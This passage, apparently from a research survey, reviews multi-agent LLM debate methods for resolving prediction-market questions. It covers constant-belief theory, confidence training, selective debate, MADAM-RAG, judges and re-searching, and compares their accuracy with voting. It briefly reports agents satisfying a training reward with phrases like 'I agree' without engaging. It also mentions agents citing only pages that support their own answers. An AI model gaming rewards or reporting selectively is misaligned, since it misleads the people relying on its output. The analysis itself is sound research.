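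The arithmetic scores also fit the theory badly. A single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, but in the first debate round that the paper lists, the agents averaged only 54%. Constant belief would not produce this drop. The debate prompt may have made the model calculate worse, or its longer responses may have hit the length limit. In later rounds, average accuracy stayed almost flat on most tests, as the theory predicts, although Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40%.

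Choi and colleagues then changed the rules so that right answers would survive more often. In an idealised version, an agent that gave a right answer at any point kept it. This raised Qwen's average to 82–84%, but it needs an answer key. Two practical versions used the majority answer instead of a key. In one, an agent could keep its answer if it matched the previous majority. Both versions improved on ordinary debate but reached at most 76.3%, just below the 76.9% of a plain vote.

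### Different starting answers and stated confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, accept the constant-belief result for ordinary debate and look for ways around it. One way is to sample ten answers, select five that include as many different answers as possible, and start the debate from those. With Qwen, at least one of the five was right on 91% of questions, compared with 79% for five random answers.

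Choosing varied starting answers provably helps if a debate is never less likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers. That assumption is doubtful for yes-or-no questions. If nine of ten sampled answers are YES and one is NO, choosing five for variety always keeps the NO, while a random five would include it half the time. Including the NO gives the debate a better chance of reaching the right answer if NO is correct, but can only hurt if YES is correct. On the full set of exam subjects in MMLU, a widely used benchmark, varied starting answers alone scored about two points below a plain vote with both models.

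The other change was to train agents to report their confidence from 0 to 10 and to use the confidence that other agents report. Training rewarded agents for right answers and for confidence that matched their accuracy. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected belief in the right answer rises over the debate if more confident answers are more often right and agents give them more weight. The example in which right answers counted 1.5 times is a special case of this result.

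Debate with both changes beat a vote on all six main benchmarks, by an average of 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. But the debate used 30 answers (ten starting answers, then four rounds of revision by five agents), while the vote used five from a model without the extra training. A vote of 30 answers from the trained model would be a fairer test.

During training, the agents learned to ignore one another and output only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues had to add a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think" to keep them responding to each other, though an agent can use such phrases without checking anyone's argument.

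When agents disagree, a resolver needs their confidence to indicate which answer is likely to be right, but the most confident agent may be the one that has misread the criteria. Training on exam questions might not prevent this, because exam questions rarely leave out the evidence needed to answer them.

### When a right answer can spread

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under different assumptions, debate can beat a vote. In its model, each response depends on an underlying concept, such as a particular reading of the question. An agent treats its peers' responses as evidence about which concept is right and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

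The theorem requires a *correct seed*, a response that fits the true concept better than any false one. A bare YES would hardly qualify, but an explanation that rules out the mistaken reading might. Given a correct seed and some technical conditions, the debate's final answer is more likely to be right than a vote on the first answers. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that this result is compatible with the constant-belief theorem. Debate is neutral when agents have nothing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it helps when one agent contributes a response that distinguishes them.

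The theorem assumes that the agents' responses are independent once the concept is fixed, so each counts as new evidence. This is a problem for agents that share a packet. Suppose YES and NO were equally likely beforehand, and one article makes NO twice as likely as YES. An agent that reads the article should put the chance of NO at 67%. If it then hears two other agents quote the article and treats them as independent sources, it will double the odds twice more, to 8 to 1, and put the chance at 89%. Debate would then amplify a misleading article just as it amplifies a correct seed.

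The theorem also does not help much with the 114 questions that all of Kota's agents got wrong at the start, because no agent had the right verdict to show the others. An agent could still discover a mistake while explaining its answer.

### Debating only when confidence is low

If debate helps only on some questions, a system can save computing by starting one only when it is likely to help. In the system described by Yoa and colleagues, a leading agent answers first. The software estimates the leader's uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its final answer, not from the confidence it states. If uncertainty is low, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, another agent challenges it and the leader answers again. If uncertainty is still high, a supporting agent contributes, followed if necessary by one in the role of an expert.

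Under their assumptions, the gain over the leader alone is at least

$$P(U)\,\rho\,\delta.$$

Here $P(U)$ is the share of questions on which the leader is uncertain, $\rho$ is the chance that a helper then supplies a correct seed, and $\delta$ is the resulting increase in the leader's accuracy. If the leader is uncertain on 20% of questions, helpers supply a correct seed on half of those, and a seed raises accuracy by 20 points, the guaranteed gain is two points. The formula also assumes that a discussion without a seed does no harm on average, which is often false when agents mislead one another.

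Yoa and colleagues, unusually, report a comparison with voting at nearly equal cost. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

| System | Accuracy | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Ordinary debate among three agents | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Vote of seven agents | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Selective debate, run once | 87.2% | 1,100 |
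| Selective debate, run five times with a vote | 88.0% | 5,400 |

Selective debate was right on eight more questions out of 500 than the vote while using about as many tokens, which could be chance. The saving in tokens is more convincing, since a single run matched the vote's accuracy with about a fifth as many. With GPT-4.1-mini, a single run beat voting on the same problems by only 0.4 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, selective debate scored 65.2% and voting 62.7%, a difference of about five questions.

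This design's weakness is that it misses confident errors. Across 2,000 answers from the two models, those with the highest word probabilities were right 85.5% of the time, and those with the lowest 50.9%. The measure was therefore useful, but the system would accept without a challenge the 14.5% of its most confident answers that were wrong. A resolver that started a debate only when its agents disagreed would have the same problem. It would have debated Kota's 211 split questions and skipped all 114 shared errors.

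### One agent per document

When all agents read the same documents, they can easily overlook a fact that appears in only one of them. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built MADAM-RAG, a system that gives each document to a separate agent. Each agent answers from its document, and another model, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary with an explanation. The agents then read the summary and may revise their answers. This continues for up to three rounds, and the aggregator gives the final answer.

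On FaithEval, a test in which some documents contain planted false information, MADAM-RAG did much better than a single model that read all the documents together.

| Model | No documents | One model reads all | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |

With Llama, the rounds of discussion added only 5.3 points of the 15.8-point gain. The system already scored 37.8% after the first round, before any agent had seen the summary, so about two thirds of the gain came from reading the documents separately and comparing the results. The study does not compare the aggregator with a simple vote among the document agents, so it cannot show whether debate was better than voting when the evidence was divided among agents.

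This arrangement suits a resolver whose packet contains one decisive page. Suppose one of ten articles had mentioned that Glen Powell hosted *Saturday Night Live*. The agent with that article would answer YES, and the other nine would report that their articles did not mention it. A majority vote would return NO, but an aggregator could recognise that one positive report outweighs nine articles that don't mention the subject. In a test with two valid answers, MADAM-RAG's accuracy stayed fairly stable when one answer had a single supporting document and the other had up to three, while the other methods got worse.

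MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell as Wang, Prasad and colleagues increased the number of false documents from one to three, although it stayed above that of the alternatives. Dividing the evidence also makes fabrication harder to catch, because no other agent has read the document that a claim supposedly comes from. The aggregator receives only the agents' responses, so a resolver would need to check important claims against the original pages.

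Some questions also require facts from several documents. For the Medicaid contract, one document might give the size of the cuts and another the date of enactment. An agent that read only one of them could not resolve the market, and might wrongly say NO if it had to answer YES or NO. It would be safer to ask each agent for the relevant facts in its document and reach a verdict only after combining them.

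### Two sides and a judge

Another design assigns one agent to argue for YES and another to argue for NO, and a judge decides. This guarantees that one agent looks for weaknesses in the majority's answer, even when every agent would otherwise have agreed. However, one agent usually has to defend a false answer, and the judge may choose that answer if it is argued more persuasively. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* also notes that model judges tend to favour longer answers and answers at particular positions in the prompt.

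Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, used a judge only when sources disagreed. Their system retrieves up to ten articles about a health claim, labels each as supporting or refuting it, and gives more weight to articles with features of a scientific paper, such as a description of the experiment and its limitations. If the weighted agreement is high, the system follows the majority of the evidence. If not, two GPT-4o agents, one given the supporting passages and the other the refuting ones, argue for up to five rounds before a judge.

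The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The last column gives the scores of a rival system that repeatedly generates questions and searches for answers.

| Test | Claims | Weighted vote of articles | With debate | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 85.5 | 83.1 | 87.8 |
| TREC-Health | 113 | 78.3 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
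| HealthFC | 327 | 74.3 | 82.4 | 81.0 |

The agents have to weigh conflicting articles, which is closer to market resolution than a mathematics test is. Debate helped clearly on one dataset, helped slightly on another and hurt on the third. Chen, Tsai and Peng ran each system three times and reported the best result, so the small differences mean little. The debate also used more computing than the weighted vote.

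The design discards some useful information. A debate begins when the agreement score is below 0.7. At a score of 0.6, one side still has 80% of the weight, but the system gives both agents the same number of articles, so the dispute looks evenly balanced to the judge. The system also has to label every article as supporting or refuting the claim. In a resolver, an article that does not mention an event could be labeled as evidence against it, which would turn a retrieval gap into an argument for NO.

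Repeating the judge's decision can reduce random errors. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a majority vote over several judgements by GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy by four points after debates, cutting errors by 19%. When the judge heard only one adviser arguing for an assigned answer, the same vote did not raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it slightly. The one-sided advice may have misled the judge in the same direction each time, and voting cannot correct an error that most of the votes share.

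Judges also need something they can verify. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) gives prompts for debaters who must each defend an assigned answer but also adopt valid points from the other side. The prompts favour verified quotations and tests that would change the result, and warn of penalties for unsupported claims. A resolver could easily check such quotations against its saved packet.

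### Searching again during the debate

Agents debating over a fixed packet of sources can at best notice that a page is missing. If they can search again, they can look for the specific fact on which the answer depends. For example, the agents on the Medicaid question had noticed that no source showed a bill becoming law. With a search tool, one of them could have looked for a reconciliation bill signed in 2025, a much better query than the text of the question.

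The best experimental support comes from Pitre and colleagues, who found that a retrieval tool cut the failure rate of debates by about half on two sets of questions. Chen, Tsai and Peng's comparison adds support, since its repeated-search system beat both the vote and the debate on SciFact. That system involved no debate, however, so a resolver might get much of the benefit by letting a single agent search more than once.

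Disagreement should not be the only trigger for a new search, because the agents agreed on both the Glen Powell and the Medicaid questions. A better rule is to list the facts that a YES requires and search for each one that the packet neither confirms nor rules out. Every agent should then see each new page and its date. An agent that chooses its own queries and reports only the pages that support its answer could make the group more confident and less accurate.

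### Anonymous answers and rules for changing them

Several designs hide which agent gave which answer. Kota removed the names, and Choi and colleagues introduced each response only as coming from one of the agents. This should reduce the deference to supposed experts that Hu and Qu measured, though repeated claims swayed the models they tested even when the claims were attributed to no one. Anonymity does not hide how many agents agree or how confident they sound. It also prevents agents from giving more weight to a peer with a better record.

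The instructions for revising an answer vary more. Choi and colleagues told agents to use other agents' opinions as advice when revising their own. Zhu and colleagues allowed a change if another agent's reasoning gave "stronger evidence", and invited an agent to propose a new answer if it thought everyone had missed something. Kota required a specific factual error or piece of overlooked evidence before an agent changed its answer. None of these studies tested all three instructions on the same agents and questions.

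A strict rule is useful only if it blocks more bad changes than good ones. Let $R$ and $W$ be the numbers of right and wrong answers before the exchange, $b$ the share of right answers that agents abandon, and $a$ the share of wrong answers that they correct. The number of right answers then changes by

$$aW-bR.$$

Suppose agents disagree on 100 questions and half of their 300 answers are right. If a loose instruction leads them to abandon 30% of right answers and correct 30% of wrong ones, the number of right answers doesn't change. It also doesn't change if a strict instruction lowers both rates to 10%. To help, the strict instruction must lower the rate of abandoning right answers more than the rate of correcting wrong ones. Kota's agents made 43 corrections and 45 new errors, so their strict instruction may have made changes rare without making them better. Requiring an exact quotation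 from the packet would give agents a clearer test, but it could also block a correct objection that evidence is missing, because the agent would have nothing to quote.

The table below shows how these designs affect the five types of error. E marks an effect measured in an experiment, often on other kinds of question, and A marks an effect supported only by argument.

| Design | Retrieval gap | Timing error | Fabrication | Correlated misreading | Deliberation error |
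|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate over one shared packet | Cannot fill it (A) | A peer can point out the right date (A) | Peers can check the claim in the packet (A) | Rarely overturns a wrong majority (E) | Can add new errors (E) |
| One agent per document | Cannot fill it, but protects a fact found in only one source (E) | Each agent can date its own source (A) | Peers cannot check a document they have not read (A) | Limits the influence of false documents, less so as they multiply (E) | A bad summary can mislead every agent (A) |
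| Two assigned sides and a judge | Cannot fill it (A) | The opponent can challenge a date (A) | Checked quotations expose invented ones (A) | Someone must argue against the shared answer (A) | Worse than a weighted vote on one of three health tests (E) |
| New searches during the debate | Can fill it (E) | Can find a report with a clearer date (A) | Can test a claim against new sources (A) | Little help if agents already had the evidence (A) | One-sided searches can strengthen a wrong argument (A) |
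| Debate only when confidence is low | No help unless it starts a search (A) | Misses confident mistakes (A) | Misses confident inventions (A) | Accepts confident errors without debate (E) | Exposes fewer questions to discussion (A) |
| Weighting by trained confidence | Cannot fill it (A) | Helps if the agent with the right date is more confident (A) | Harmful if the invention sounds certain (A) | No help if all agents are confidently wrong (A) | Agents abandon fewer right answers (E) |
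| Anonymous answers | No effect (A) | No effect (A) | Removes the authority of a named source (A) | No effect on errors made before the exchange (A) | Less deference to experts, but repetition still persuades (E) |
| Changes only for specific evidence | No effect (A) | Allows a correction based on a stated date (A) | Blocks unsupported claims if agents check them (A) | Can protect a shared wrong answer (A) | Should reduce harmful changes, but also corrections (A) |
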